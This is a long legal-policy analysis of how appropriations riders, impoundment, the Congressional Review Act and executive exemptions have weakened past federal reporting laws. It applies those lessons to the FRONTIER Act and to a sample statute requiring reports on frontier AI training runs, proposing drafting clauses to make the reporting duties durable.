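In 2007 two California senators secured $3.5 million for the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) to set up a greenhouse gas registry. Inside Climate News' *Reducing Methane From Livestock Is Critical for Stabilizing the Climate* describes what followed. The EPA's 2009 rule covered about 13,000 facilities that emitted more than 25,000 tons a year, and only 50 to 100 of them were livestock operations. These farms had to report emissions from manure but not from digestion, which the EPA considered too hard to measure. Farm groups still feared that reporting would lead to regulation. In spring 2009, before the rule was final, Iowa Republican Tom Latham added a rider to a spending bill.

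The rider has been in every yearly spending law since. Democrats took it out of a 2022 bill, and Republicans negotiated it back in. The 2026 version, section 434 of the environment part of the spending law, bars money for any rule provision that "requires mandatory reporting of greenhouse gas emissions from manure management systems". The manure requirement is still in the EPA's regulations, but the EPA tells companies that it isn't implementing the requirement.

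Riders succeed because Congress has to pass a spending law or shut down the government. Opponents of a program need to get one sentence into a bill of many hundreds of pages, and its supporters would have to hold up the whole bill to remove it. Riders have also targeted reporting rules for other industries. A fact sheet from Rep. Bobby Scott's office describes one that would block money for extra oversight of gun dealers whose guns often turn up in crimes, unless the program loosened its reporting thresholds.

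If the 2029 spending law barred the use of funds "made available by this or any other Act" to carry out the sample statute, Commerce couldn't read the reports, ask questions or refer a violation to the Justice Department. The Comptroller General couldn't handle copies of the reports either, because "any other Act" includes the law that funds GAO. A rider limited to "this Act" in the bill that funds Commerce wouldn't restrict GAO.

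Companies would still have to file reports if a rider cut off the program's funds. The Supreme Court dealt with a similar question in *Maine Community Health Options v. United States* (2020). The 2010 health care law had promised payments to insurers that lost money on its new markets, and Congress then used riders to cut off most of the funds. The Court held, 8–1, that the riders had not repealed the promise and that the government owed the insurers about $12 billion. That case concerned the government's own debt, but its reasoning applies at least as well to a company's duty to report. States could still sue over a missing report. A rider in a yearly law normally ends with that year's money, so a later Secretary could also ask for the logs.

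Compliance would probably still suffer, because companies would see little point in sending reports to an office that is forbidden to open them, and a judge might be lenient with a company that stopped.

### Money that a president withholds

The Impoundment Control Act of 1974 lets a president ask Congress to cancel money it has already appropriated, and withhold the money for 45 days while Congress considers the request. If Congress doesn't agree in that time, the president has to release the money. But most appropriations for running an agency expire on September 30, so a president who sends the request in the last weeks of the fiscal year can withhold the money until it expires, which is called a pocket rescission.

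In 2025 Trump blocked $4.9 billion in foreign aid with the first pocket rescission in nearly 50 years, according to Freking (2026) in *Watchdog says Trump can't cancel more than $800M in spending*. Judge Amir Ali ordered the administration to commit $4 billion of it. SCOTUSblog reported that he accepted officials' discretion over how to spend the money but said they had to spend it. The Supreme Court put his order on hold four days before the money expired. According to JURIST's *US Supreme Court lets Trump freeze $4 billion in foreign aid* (2025), it did so because it was persuaded, at least for the time being, that the 1974 act stops private groups from suing to enforce spending laws, and because the case touched foreign affairs. The Court's order was not a final ruling.

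The next year, Trump moved on to domestic programs. On September 25, 2026, five days before the fiscal year ended and with the House away until after the elections, he proposed cancelling $810 million from 11 accounts. GAO's *Impoundment Control Act of 1974* (2026) concluded that the act allows only temporary withholding, so the president can't withhold money until it expires. According to Roll Call's *Trump’s funding cancellation violates budget law, GAO says* (2026), the White House replied that the act doesn't expressly forbid this, and its budget director, Russell Vought, called GAO "hyper partisan". The opinion has little practical effect unless GAO sues, which it has done under this act only once, in 1975.

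The Regulatory Review's *Federal Spending Will Be the Next Big Separation-of-Powers Fight* (2026) cites a count of more than 160 lawsuits over the administration's spending decisions. The Supreme Court had issued only emergency orders in the three that had reached it by July. Two were about cancelled grants, and in both the majority thought claims for the grant money belonged in a specialized court for contract disputes with the government.

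A reporting office's funding would be even harder to defend in court, because the office pays nobody outside the government. If the White House withheld the $5 million, no aid group or university would lose a grant, and it is hard to say who could sue. It would be better for Congress to appropriate the money "to remain available until expended", so that a late-September request to cancel it couldn't delay spending until the money expired.

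### Where the FRONTIER Act's fees would go

The FRONTIER Act's registration fees would not free the registry from Congress's yearly funding decisions. The fees must be "sufficient to offset" the cost of running the registry, but section 4(k)(4) of the House text doesn't allow the agency to keep or spend them.

Under a law that dates from 1849, an official who receives money for the government must deposit all of it in the Treasury unless another law allows otherwise. Suppose registration cost the office $500,000 a year and 20 developers each paid a $25,000 fee. The fees would go to the Treasury's general fund, and the office would still need an appropriation to pay its clerks. Commerce's lawyers could argue that the word "offset" implies a right to spend the money, but GAO ordinarily looks for a clear grant of that right.

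Congress has two standard ways to write a fee provision. It can let an agency spend fees only up to an amount set in each year's spending law, as it does with the Food and Drug Administration's fees for reviewing new drugs, so the agency still depends on a yearly vote. Or it can make the fees available "without further appropriation", so the agency can spend them without that vote. For the sample statute, a $10,000 fee with each of the estimated 520 reports a year would raise $5.2 million, enough to pay for the 20 readers. A developer would pay $20,000 for the opening and closing reports on a run whose computing cost $168 million.

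### The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau

The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB) shows how much separate funding can protect an agency. The Dodd-Frank Act, the 2010 financial reform law, created the bureau and let it draw money from the Federal Reserve instead of asking Congress every year. Each quarter the Fed transfers the amount the bureau's director considers reasonably necessary, up to a cap. A lenders' group argued that this violated Congress's power over spending. In 2024 the Supreme Court upheld the arrangement 7–2, ruling that a law is an appropriation if it names a source of public money and the purposes for which the money may be spent.

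The arrangement protected the bureau's funding from hostile Congresses for over a decade, but it let the bureau's own director decline the money. In February 2025 Vought, the bureau's acting director and also head of the White House budget office, told the Fed that the bureau needed no money for the next quarter. That November, the Justice Department argued that the bureau could draw only on the Fed's profits, at a time when the Fed had been running losses.

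Judges have rejected that theory. Law360's *Ore. Judge Rejects CFPB Funding Cutoff Theory* reports that an Oregon federal judge ruled in September 2026 that the bureau's head can't refuse to replenish its funds. The administration had already suspended the policy. *Another judge rejects Trump's attempt to halt CFPB funding* (Berry, 2026) reports two similar decisions.

Congress also cut the bureau's funding cap in July 2025, from 12 percent to 6.5 percent of a figure based on the Fed's expenses. It did so in a budget reconciliation bill, which the Senate can pass by simple majority. A year later, Vought asked a House panel to further limit the bureau's funding and powers, as Law360's *'Bind Our Agency': Vought Urges House To Curb CFPB Powers* reports.

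The statute should set the amount of funding itself, so that nobody has to request it. The reporting duty should not depend on that funding, because Congress can take back money through reconciliation much more easily than it can repeal the duty. Senate rules let members strip from a reconciliation bill any provision that has no real effect on the budget. Taking back $50 million clearly affects the budget, but repealing a duty to send Commerce a two-page report has almost no effect on it.

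### How Congress cancels a regulation

The Congressional Review Act of 1996 gives Congress a fast way to cancel an agency's rule:

1. The agency sends the rule to the House, the Senate and GAO. GAO's *FAQs on the Congressional Review Act* notes that the rule can't take effect before then.
2. Members have 60 days, not counting long recesses, to introduce a resolution of disapproval.
3. For 60 days on which the Senate meets, 30 senators can force the resolution out of committee. Debate is limited to ten hours and nobody can filibuster, so a simple majority passes it. The House uses its ordinary procedure, which needs only a majority anyway.
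4. The president signs or vetoes the resolution.
5. If it becomes law, the rule is void, as though it had never taken effect. The agency may not issue another in "substantially the same form" unless a later statute specifically authorizes it.

Presidents rarely sign resolutions canceling their own agencies' rules, so the Congressional Review Act would matter little without its carry-over provision. If an agency sends Congress a rule when either chamber has fewer than 60 working days left in its yearly session, the 60-day periods for disapproving the rule restart on the 15th working day of the next session. After an election, a new Congress and a new president can therefore cancel rules from the old president's last months. In recent presidential election years, the cutoff for carry-over has fallen between mid-June and late August.

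Congress cancelled one rule under the Congressional Review Act before 2017. According to the Congressional Research Service, it cancelled 15 in 2017, one in 2018 and three in 2021. *The Congressional Review Act in 2025* (Hart-Curran, 2026) records that Congress cancelled 22 rules in 2025, out of 70 that members had tried to cancel.

The 2025 total includes documents that agencies had never thought of as rules. The Interior Department had not sent Congress four of its land-use plans. Members asked GAO whether the plans were rules, GAO concluded that they were, and its opinions started the 60 days. Congress also cancelled three federal waivers for California's vehicle emissions standards, although GAO and the Senate's parliamentarian had both advised that the act didn't apply. Commerce should send Congress every form, guidance note and FAQ page about counting operations as soon as it publishes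 them, because Congress could cancel an unsent document years later.

The exact meaning of "substantially the same" is unsettled. In August 2025 a federal appeals court became the first to apply the phrase, in a case about a reporting rule. Congress had cancelled a broad Federal Communications Commission rule on customers' privacy in 2017, including its section on reporting data breaches. In 2024 the commission issued a new rule only on data breaches. The majority compared the two rules as wholes and found them different enough. The dissenting judge compared the new rule with just the old section on data breaches and saw only minor changes. The commission is now reconsidering the 2024 rule, so the decision may not last.

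### The oil and mining payments rule

The cancellation most relevant to a reporting law came in 2017, when Congress overturned a rule issued under Section 1504 of the Dodd-Frank Act. That section required the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) to make oil, gas and mining companies report what they paid to governments, project by project. The sponsors wanted people in resource-rich countries to see what their officials had received. Congress gave the SEC 270 days to write the rule, and companies did not have to report until it did.

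The SEC missed the deadline by more than a year. Oxfam, the anti-poverty charity, sued in May 2012, and the SEC adopted a rule that August. The oil industry then sued. In July 2013 a federal judge threw the rule out, because the SEC had wrongly assumed that the statute required it to publish each company's full report and had given poor reasons for refusing any exemption for countries that forbid disclosure. Oxfam sued again in 2014, and another judge found that the SEC was unlawfully delaying a replacement.

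The SEC adopted its second rule on June 27, 2016. The carry-over turned out to cover rules sent to Congress after June 13. The House voted to cancel the rule on February 1, 2017, the Senate voted 52–47 to do the same two days later, and Trump signed the resolution on February 14.

Section 1504 remained in force, so the SEC still had to write a rule, but it couldn't write the same one. It adopted a third version in December 2020 by a vote of 3–2. Most companies filed their first reports in September 2024, more than 14 years after Congress passed the law. Under the 2016 rule they would have started in 2019.

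Besides coming later, the 2020 rule requires less detail than the 2016 rule, which treated each contract as a project. The 2020 rule lets a company combine all its contracts in one province or state if they involve the same resource and the same method of extraction. A company that paid $40 million, $25 million and $5 million for three onshore oil fields in one province would have reported each payment under the 2016 rule, but can now report only the $70 million total. People living beside the smallest field then can't tell how much the government received for it. The 2020 rule also exempts smaller companies, allows exemptions where foreign law or an old contract forbids disclosure, gives companies more time to report, and reduces their liability for errors.

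Critics argued that the SEC had weakened the rule more than the ban on reissuing it required. They may be right, but no court had yet ruled on "substantially the same", so a cautious agency had a reason to change a lot. The Congressional Research Service's *Congressional Review Act Issues for the 117th Congress* lists only one other cancelled rule that an agency had reissued by then, a Labor Department rule on drug tests for people claiming unemployment benefits.

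The 2017 vote cancelled the only text that required anyone to report. If Congress had itself required companies to report and defined "project" in 2010, the vote would have cancelled only details.

A 2022 law came closer to surviving the cancellation of its rule. The law itself imposed a charge on methane leaks from oil and gas facilities and told the EPA to write the rule for collecting it. Congress cancelled the rule in 2025 but, as Hart-Curran notes, needed a second law that year to delay the charge until 2034. The second law was the reconciliation bill that also cut the CFPB's cap. A charge clearly affects the budget, but a reporting requirement may not.

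### Which AI rules a new Congress could cancel in 2029

Trump's term ends on January 20, 2029. The table assumes, as before, that the FRONTIER Act or the sample statute became law on March 1, 2027.

| Rule | Sent to Congress | Open to the 2029 carry-over? | What a cancellation would leave |
|---|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act licensing of assessors, on time | August 28, 2027 | No | Not applicable |
| The same rule, a year late | August 28, 2028 | Almost certainly | No way to license assessors, so continuing assessment might never begin |
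| FRONTIER Act threshold increase | October 2028 | Yes | The bill's own 10^26 |
| Sample statute's threshold, lowered to 3 × 10^24 | October 2028 | Yes | The statute's own 10^25 |

Congress would have until about the middle of 2028 to cancel the August 2027 rules. A resolution before then would need the signature of Trump, whose own Commerce Department would have issued the rules. A new Secretary in 2029 could still try to repeal them, but only through a new rulemaking.

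The late licensing rule would be in the same position as the SEC's. The FRONTIER Act spells out much of what the licensing rule must contain, so any replacement would look a lot like the cancelled one. A very large developer could sue to block the replacement on that ground and delay its own assessments for years.

Disapproval of a threshold rule would be less serious, because the number in the statute would apply again automatically. But the ban on similar rules would remain. If Congress disapproved a rule lowering the threshold to 3 × 10^24, a Secretary who wanted 5 × 10^24 in 2031 couldn't be sure that it was different enough. The Sixth Circuit's comparison of whole rules wouldn't help, because the whole rule would be one number.

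The FRONTIER Act's timetable makes this worse because its first threshold review would be due by March 1, 2029, six weeks into the new presidency. An Under Secretary who wanted to finish before leaving would probably issue the rule in the months when the next Congress could disapprove it. If the review were due on March 1 of every even-numbered year, an agency that had prepared its rule in advance could issue it by May, before that period usually begins.

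An agency can also spread its risk by issuing the definitions, the report contents and the threshold as separate rules. Each disapproval resolution cancels only one rule and may take up to ten hours of Senate time.

### Clauses for money and cancelled rules

The next two clauses would follow the one on expiry:

The draft law appropriates $50 million to the Secretary and $5 million to the Comptroller General to carry it out, from unappropriated Treasury money that remains available until spent. Beginning ten years after enactment, a person must pay $10,000 with each report, and the Secretary may spend these fees on carrying out the law without further appropriation. A report filed without the fee still satisfies the duty to report. Lack of money or a legal limit on spending does not excuse or delay the duties of anyone other than the United States. If Congress disapproves a regulation issued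 under the law, the definitions, contents and threshold stated in the law itself apply instead. A person who relied on the regulation must file any report then owed within 30 days and is not liable for the delay. Section 801(b)(2) of title 5, United States Code, does not apply to regulations issued under the law.

Paragraph (r)(1) pays for 20 people for ten years. GAO's share is separate because the White House budget office controls the release of money to executive agencies but not to GAO. Congress could still take the money back, as it has done with more than half of the roughly $80 billion it gave the Internal Revenue Service in 2022 to spend over a decade. House rules bar committees other than Appropriations from reporting a bill that appropriates money, so the sponsors would need a waiver. If they can't get one, they could start the fees at once.

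Paragraph (s)(1) uses the same idea as the default report form. The 30 days are there because a cancelled rule is treated as if it had never existed. For example, a rule of October 2028 could raise the threshold to 10^27, and a company could then begin a run of 5 × 10^26 in late April 2029 without reporting it. If the president signed a resolution cancelling the rule in May, the company's opening report would immediately be late without the 30 days.

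Paragraph (s)(2) removes only the ban on similar rules. Congress could go further and exempt the regulations from the whole Congressional Review Act, as it did for the Federal Reserve's rules on monetary policy. But if a hostile Secretary raised the threshold to 10^27 in the autumn of 2028, a full exemption would take away the quickest way for a new Congress and president to undo the change. The exemption might also fail to prevent disapproval. The Senate judges its own procedures, and a majority that ignored its parliamentarian over California's waivers in 2025 could ignore an exemption too. Once the president signed a disapproval resolution, it would be a later law and would probably prevail over the exemption.

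## Limiting what a later president can undo

The clauses on money and cancelled rules protect the sample statute mainly against a later Congress. A president who dislikes a reporting law can weaken it without Congress's help.

An executive order can't repeal or suspend a statute. Trump could end the 2023 requirement with one line in a list of revoked orders because it rested on another president's order. If a president tried to revoke the sample statute the same way in January 2029, companies would still have to file every report. But the order could also tell the Commerce Secretary and the attorney general to stop suing companies that don't file, to grant every exemption the statute allows, and to postpone or rewrite the regulations. The Secretary could also dismiss the staff who read the reports or leave the reports unread.

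A president can undo a law's effect just by refusing to enforce it. In April 2024 Congress barred app stores from carrying TikTok after January 19, 2025, unless its Chinese owner sold it. The Supreme Court upheld the law two days before the deadline. On January 20, Trump told the attorney general not to enforce it for 75 days, and he extended the pause four times, until a deal for TikTok's US business closed in January 2026. The law put the duty directly on companies, set a deadline and carried penalties of up to $5,000 per user. But only the attorney general could sue to enforce it, and the attorney general had promised the app stores in writing not to.

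### How a company-ownership law lost nearly all its filers

The Corporate Transparency Act is the closest precedent for a reporting law that a later administration stripped of most of its effect. Congress enacted it on January 1, 2021, as part of a defense bill that Trump had vetoed for other reasons. Before the act, people could generally form a company in the United States without naming its owners, and criminals used such companies to hide money. The act required most small companies to report the name, birth date, address and identity-document number of each person who controlled them or owned at least a quarter of them. The reports go to the Treasury's Financial Crimes Enforcement Network (FinCEN), which keeps them confidential but can share them with police and prosecutors.

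The Corporate Transparency Act required companies to report their owners "in accordance with regulations", and the duty began only when those regulations took effect. Congress gave the Treasury a year to write them. FinCEN, the Treasury bureau responsible, took 21 months, and its rule took effect on January 1, 2024, three years after the act passed. Companies that already existed had until January 1, 2025, to file.

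Lawsuits interrupted that schedule. In March 2024 a federal judge in Alabama held the act unconstitutional, but the ruling covered only the plaintiffs. On December 3, four weeks before the deadline, a judge in Texas blocked the act nationwide, and another Texas judge issued a similar order in January 2025. The Supreme Court suspended the first Texas order on January 23, granting a request the Biden administration had made in its last weeks, according to Butler Eagle's *Supreme Court allows small business registration rule to take effect*. The judge who issued the second order suspended it on February 18. FinCEN then gave an estimated 32 million small entities until March 21 to file, according to Law360's *Smith et al v. United States Department of The Treasury et al*.

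The government was now free to enforce the act. Twelve days later, on March 2, the Treasury announced that it wouldn't enforce it against US citizens or domestic companies. On March 26 it published FinCEN's *Beneficial Ownership Information Reporting Requirement Revision and Deadline Extension* (2025), an interim final rule that exempted every company formed in the United States. Foreign companies registered to do business in the country still had to report, but not about their American owners.

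The act itself allowed this. Besides exempting 23 kinds of business, it let the Treasury Secretary exempt "any entity or class of entities" by regulation. The Secretary had to find that reports from the class "would not serve the public interest" and would not be "highly useful" in fighting financial crime and protecting national security. The attorney general and the Secretary of Homeland Security had to agree in writing. The Treasury Secretary made both findings for all domestic companies, and the other two officials agreed. For American owners of foreign companies, the Treasury relied on the Bank Secrecy Act, the older law to which Congress had attached this one. A clause in that law permits "appropriate exemptions" from any of its requirements.

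FinCEN said a change of administration had led it to reweigh the reports' usefulness against their cost to small businesses. It noted that the Treasury had earlier called the lack of ownership information a key weakness in the fight against money laundering, and conceded that it hadn't yet done the "robust quantitative analysis" needed to estimate what the lost reports were worth. It issued the rule without first taking comments because, it said, the March 21 deadline left no time. FinCEN had set that deadline itself about five weeks earlier.

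The final rule followed in August 2026. FinCEN expects about 28,000 foreign companies to report in the first year and puts the yearly cost of reporting at $22 million, down from about $9 billion, according to the Department of Justice's *Brief for the Respondents in Opposition* (2026). Fewer than one in a thousand of the originally expected filers still have to report. FinCEN will also delete what Americans had already reported, according to the U.S. Department of the Treasury's *FinCEN Permanently Ends Beneficial Ownership Reporting Requirements* (2026). Aschettino's *FinCEN Permanently Frees U.S. Companies and Persons From CTA Beneficial Ownership Reporting* describes the plan as a one-time deletion coordinated with the National Archives.

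No court has struck down the exemption, and the act itself stands. A federal appeals court reversed the Alabama decision in December 2025 and upheld the act. When the losing businesses went to the Supreme Court, the Department of Justice defended the act, although the government was applying it to almost nobody. The department argued that the government "has not purported to amend or repeal the Act", because Congress had authorized exemptions, and that the new rule had probably left the businesses with nothing to sue about.

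On October 27, 2026, 20 states and the District of Columbia sued in federal court in Oregon to restore the reports. They say that FinCEN exempted 99.9 percent of businesses, gave no reasonable explanation and didn't properly consult the two officials who had to concur, according to the Illinois Attorney General's *Attorney General Raoul Leads Lawsuit Against Trump Administration Rule* (2026). They also asked the court to stop the deletion, which FinCEN plans to finish by February 2027. Sidley's *State Attorneys General Sue to Challenge FinCEN's Beneficial Ownership Reporting Rule* notes that the exemptions remain in force and that it was unclear whether FinCEN had begun deleting.

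A later Treasury Secretary could reverse the exemptions by regulation, though that wouldn't restore the deleted records. Some states that oppose the Corporate Transparency Act have warned the Supreme Court that it could "spring back to life" under a new administration, according to Thomson Reuters' *Corporate Transparency Act Challenges Still Pending as SCOTUS Term Wraps Up*. Congress may still repeal the act. A House committee was due to consider a repeal bill in spring 2026, according to Leddy's *Group Urges Supreme Court to Hear Corporate Transparency Act Case*.

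### Exemption powers

Congress limited the Treasury's power to grant exemptions by requiring a regulation, two findings and the agreement of three officials. But the president can fire all three officials, and no particular fact can disprove a judgment about the "public interest". The act also set no limit on how large an exempted class could be.

The states can cite *MCI v. AT&T*, a 1994 Supreme Court case about another filing duty. The Communications Act required telephone companies to file their rates with the Federal Communications Commission (FCC) but let the agency "modify" the requirement. The FCC made filing optional for every long-distance company except the dominant one, AT&T. The Court held that "modify" means a modest change and doesn't allow an agency to remove a statute's central requirement for 40 percent of an industry. The Treasury's position is stronger, because "exempt"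 plainly allows complete relief, but the states can still argue that a "class of entities" can't include nearly all entities.

The FRONTIER Act would let the Under Secretary raise the compute threshold without limit, which would have the same effect as an exemption, though the Act doesn't call it one. This power is looser than the Treasury's in one respect, because no other official has to agree. Under the U.S. House of Representatives text, every regulation must go through the ordinary procedure in section 553 of title 5, which includes the "good cause" exception that FinCEN relied on to skip prior comments. An increase couldn't take effect for 180 days, which would give opponents some time to sue.

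The bill also contains a smaller exemption. A large developer must send a summary of the risks from its internal use of models every three months, or on "another reasonable schedule" that it specifies in writing and the Under Secretary agrees to. A friendly Under Secretary could accept a summary every three years. The schedule only has to be "reasonable", and outsiders couldn't dispute that because the bill doesn't require anyone to publish these agreements.

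The sample statute has no exemption power, and it forbids the Secretary to define a covered run or cluster out of the law. It does let the Secretary raise the threshold, but only to 10^27 operations and only for three years at a time. If the sponsors have to concede more, they could offer this:

> The Secretary may by regulation exempt a class of training runs if the Secretary finds, on evidence published with the proposed regulation, that models trained in the class cannot materially help anyone cause mass casualties. The Secretary shall take public comment before issuing any exemption. The exemptions in force may not together cover more than one-tenth of the reports filed in the previous year. Each exemption lapses after two years.

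With 520 reports a year, the limit would be 52. The Treasury's exemption would have failed that test immediately, whatever the Secretary found. A determined Secretary could still publish weak evidence and renew the exemption every two years, but each renewal would need a new rulemaking that opponents could challenge.

Congress also has to check how existing law would apply to the new section. The Bank Secrecy Act's general power to make "appropriate exemptions" predated the ownership reports but applied to them because Congress put them in the same part of the US Code. A drafter who adds training-run reports to an existing act to save time may make them subject to a waiver power that nobody mentioned in the debate.

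### When a court can order an agency to act

Refusals to enforce are harder to challenge than exemptions. In *Heckler v. Chaney* (1985), prisoners sentenced to death by lethal injection asked the Food and Drug Administration to act against the use of drugs it hadn't approved for that purpose. The agency declined, and the Supreme Court held that courts should normally presume they can't review such a decision, because agencies are better placed than judges to decide which violations deserve their limited money and which cases they could win. Plaintiffs can overcome the presumption if the statute contains guidelines for enforcement. The Court also left open whether courts could review a general policy so extreme that the agency has abandoned its legal responsibilities, but plaintiffs seldom prove that.

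A different rule applies when the agency has failed to do something specific. A 1976 law required the Interior Department to keep possible wilderness areas suitable for preservation, and environmental groups sued because off-road vehicles were damaging such areas in Utah. In *Norton v. Southern Utah Wilderness Alliance* (2004), the Supreme Court unanimously ruled against them because a court can compel an agency only to take a discrete action that the law requires, and looking after land well is not a discrete action. Issuing a regulation by a set date is a discrete action, so a court can order the agency to issue it but can't dictate what it says.

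The plaintiff also needs standing, meaning a concrete injury that the court can remedy. In *United States v. Texas* (2023), Texas and Louisiana sued to make the federal government arrest more noncitizens, citing statutes under which officials "shall" arrest certain groups. The Supreme Court held, 8–1, that the states lacked standing. Plaintiffs would probably also lack standing to enforce a clause under which the attorney general "shall prosecute" every company that fails to report.

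A duty to publish information is easier to enforce in court than a duty to collect confidential reports. In *FEC v. Akins* (1998), voters challenged the Federal Election Commission's refusal to make a lobbying group disclose its donors and spending. The Supreme Court let them sue because they had been denied information that the law entitled the public to see. Training-run reports are confidential, so members of the public could not claim the same injury if the reports stopped. If the statute also required the Secretary to publish yearly totals, a researcher or newspaper could sue over missing totals.

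Applied to the FRONTIER Act, these rules give some duties much more support than others:

| Task in the bill | Wording | Could a court order it? | Who might sue |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rules for licensing assessors | "Shall", within 180 days | Yes, but not their content | A firm that wants a license |
| Public list of registered developers | "Shall", no date | Probably, after a long delay | Anyone who wants to read it |
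| Review of each developer's incident report | "Shall", no date | Doubtful | Hardly anyone, since the reports are secret |
| Yearly incident report to Congress | "Shall", from January 1, 2028 | Unlikely | Courts usually leave this to Congress |
| Rules for states to opt in | "May" | No | Nobody |
| Emergency orders | "May" | No | Nobody |

The firm that wants a license is the best plaintiff in the table because it loses business every month the rules are late. If the bill became law on March 1, 2027, and said that the Under Secretary "shall" issue the opt-in rules within 180 days, a state could go to court on August 29. The present wording doesn't require the Under Secretary to issue them at all, even though the states' own right to sue developers may depend on them.

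Winning a suit over a missed rulemaking deadline takes time and may not achieve much. Oxfam sued twice over the SEC's late rule on oil and mining payments, and companies still filed nothing for more than a decade. An agency under a court order can also issue a weak rule on the last permitted day. Deadlines for the government are therefore useful as a supplement to duties that bind companies directly.

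### Section 8(l) of the FRONTIER Act

The bill's strongest limit on a later president is in section 8, on emergency orders. Subsection (l) makes that section the "exclusive means" by which any federal official, "including the President", may restrict a frontier model on the ground that it presents an imminent catastrophic risk. The subsection covers any action with the purpose or effect of limiting a developer's training, release or internal use of a model. Other laws don't authorize such an action unless they expressly refer to section 8. An action taken outside the section is unenforceable, and the developer can ask the federal district court in Washington to block it.

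Subsection (l) names the president so that there is no doubt about whom it covers. The general law on suing agencies doesn't say whether it applies to the president, and in *Franklin v. Massachusetts* (1992) the Supreme Court refused to assume that it does. If a president relied on emergency economic powers or the Defense Production Act to halt a model that might imminently help to make a weapon, the developer could argue that Congress had barred that use of those powers. The government would instead have to use the Commerce Secretary's procedure, with its written findings, hearing and expiry dates.

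However, the subsection's limit applies only if imminent catastrophic risk is all or a substantial part of the government's reason for acting. When the Trump administration used export controls in June 2026 to keep foreign nationals from using Anthropic's Fable 5, it could have said that its reason was foreign access and not an imminent disaster. A court could look behind the stated reason, but courts are reluctant to do that on national security questions. The president could also argue that Congress can't take away the constitutional power to respond to an attack, and section 8 expressly leaves courts free to hear constitutional claims.

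A later Congress could override the subsection without meaning to. In *Dorsey v. United States* (2012), the Supreme Court said that one Congress can't require a later one to use particular words when it changes the law. If a 2030 statute clearly let the Energy Secretary suspend dangerous models, a court would probably apply that statute even if it never mentioned section 8.

Subsection (l) doesn't require anyone to protect the public. The Secretary "may" issue an emergency order, so nobody could sue to obtain one. An independent assessor who concludes that a model poses an imminent catastrophic risk must refer it to the Secretary within 72 hours, but the referral is only for "consideration", and the bill sets no deadline for a decision. A president who opposed restrictions could tell the Secretary to do nothing, and the subsection would then stop the Energy or Homeland Security Secretary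 from stepping in on the same ground. This limit is reasonable because it protects developers from several agencies at once, but it leaves the public's protection dependent on a single official whom the president can dismiss.

Subsection (l) also gives the right to sue to a party with a strong incentive to use it, since a developer will sue immediately if the government shuts down its main product. A waiver of a reporting duty helps developers and injures nobody in particular, so copying the "exclusive means" language into a reporting law would achieve little unless someone other than the developers could invoke it in court.

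### Safeguards and what defeats them

Yearly reports to Congress are the easiest safeguard to obtain. They give a committee chair a date to ask questions, and a missing report is a warning, but they fail if the committee doesn't care. In *NRDC v. Hodel* (1988), the federal appeals court in Washington declined to judge whether an Interior Secretary's report was good enough, because that was for Congress to decide. Congress also loses track of what it has asked for, and in 1995 it passed a law ending a long list of recurring reports.

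Requiring companies to send a copy of each filing directly to a second recipient, such as the Comptroller General, gives more protection. If Commerce deleted its files, as FinCEN plans to do with Americans' reports, the Comptroller General's copies would survive. A recipient legally entitled to the information may also have grounds to sue when it stops arriving. In December 2025, states challenging the defunding of the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau relied partly on the bureau's legal duty to collect consumer complaints and share them with states (Oregon Department of Justice, *Attorney General Rayfield Sues Trump Administration to Defend Critical Consumer Protection Efforts*, 2025). The arrangement stops working if companies stop filing, since the Comptroller General can't penalize them. The president also nominates each new Comptroller General, from candidates suggested by congressional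 leaders, so one appointment can shape that office for 15 years.

Outside enforcers can act when the Justice Department won't. State attorneys general are the best option, and the sample statute already lets them sue, but they have other priorities and know little about who is training what.

Lawsuits by private citizens are a poor substitute for government enforcement. The 1986 chemical reporting law let citizens sue companies that didn't report. When an environmental group gave notice that it would sue a Chicago steel company that had filed nothing for years, the company filed its overdue reports. The group sued anyway, and in *Steel Co. v. Citizens for a Better Environment* (1998), the Supreme Court held that it had no standing, partly because any penalty would go to the Treasury and wouldn't repair the group's injury.

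Congress could get around that by letting a whistleblower sue on the government's behalf for a share of the penalty, as the False Claims Act does for fraud against the government. But in *United States ex rel. Polansky v. Executive Health Resources* (2023), the Supreme Court confirmed that the Justice Department can step into such a suit and have it dismissed. Whistleblower suits would therefore help if an administration neglected the law, but an administration hostile to it could use this power to end them.

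Limits on reorganization protect the office that reads the reports. Under a 1950 reorganization plan, the Commerce Secretary can assign the Secretary's functions to any officer or employee of the department, so the work could go to one person in an unrelated office, such as one that deals with fisheries. The department's spending laws usually require it to notify the appropriations committees before using money to reorganize offices, but those laws last only a year, so a permanent notice requirement is better. A Secretary could still comply with that requirement and leave the office unstaffed.

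### A clause against waivers

The following text would come after the clause on cancelled rules:

> (t) LIMITS ON THE EXECUTIVE BRANCH. (1) No officer of the United States, including the President, may exempt a person from this section, or waive, suspend or postpone a person's duty under it, except by a regulation under subsection (i)(2). A promise by the United States not to enforce this section is not a defense, but a court may consider it in setting a penalty.
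>
> (2) By March 1 of each year, the Secretary shall publish, for the previous calendar year, the numbers of reports received, reports found late or missing, questions sent, and violations referred to the Attorney General.
>
> (3) Within 60 days after receiving a report, the Secretary shall record in writing whether it is complete and send the record to the Comptroller General.
>
> (4) The Secretary and the Comptroller General shall each keep every report for at least 15 years.
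>
> (5) The Secretary may move the duties described in subsection (h) to another office of the Department of Commerce 90 days after notifying Congress of the reasons and the official who will be responsible.
>
> (6) A State, or a person deprived of information by a breach of paragraph (2), may sue in a United States district court to compel any act that this section requires the Secretary to take by a set date.

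Suppose in 2029 the Secretary announced that no company needed to report until 2033. Under paragraph (1), the announcement would have no legal effect. A state could sue a company that stopped filing, and a later attorney general could seek penalties for violations up to five years old. The company could fairly argue that it had relied on the government's word, so the judge could reduce the penalty, perhaps to almost nothing for the period before a court rejected the announcement. Even so, the remaining risk would be enough for a careful company's lawyers to advise it to keep filing two short reports for each run.

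Paragraph (3) turns the duty to read the reports into an act with a deadline, which is the kind of act a court can compel under *Norton*. It can't ensure that anyone reads them well. A state suing under paragraph (6) would argue that it stood to lose its share of penalties and its yearly list of filers, but a strict judge might find that this isn't enough to let it sue. Anyone who wanted the published totals would have a simpler case.

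### The case for leaving discretion

Voters choose presidents partly to change how the government uses its power, and no administration can enforce every law fully. Treasury officials had real reasons to narrow the ownership reports. The original rule would have cost businesses about $9 billion a year, most of the companies were small and law-abiding, and banks already had to ask many of them about their owners when they opened accounts. An exemption power also makes a change of policy public. To use it, the Treasury had to publish its reasons and answer comments, and states could challenge the result. Without that power, the administration could have relied on its March 2 announcement alone, which would have been much harder to contest in court.

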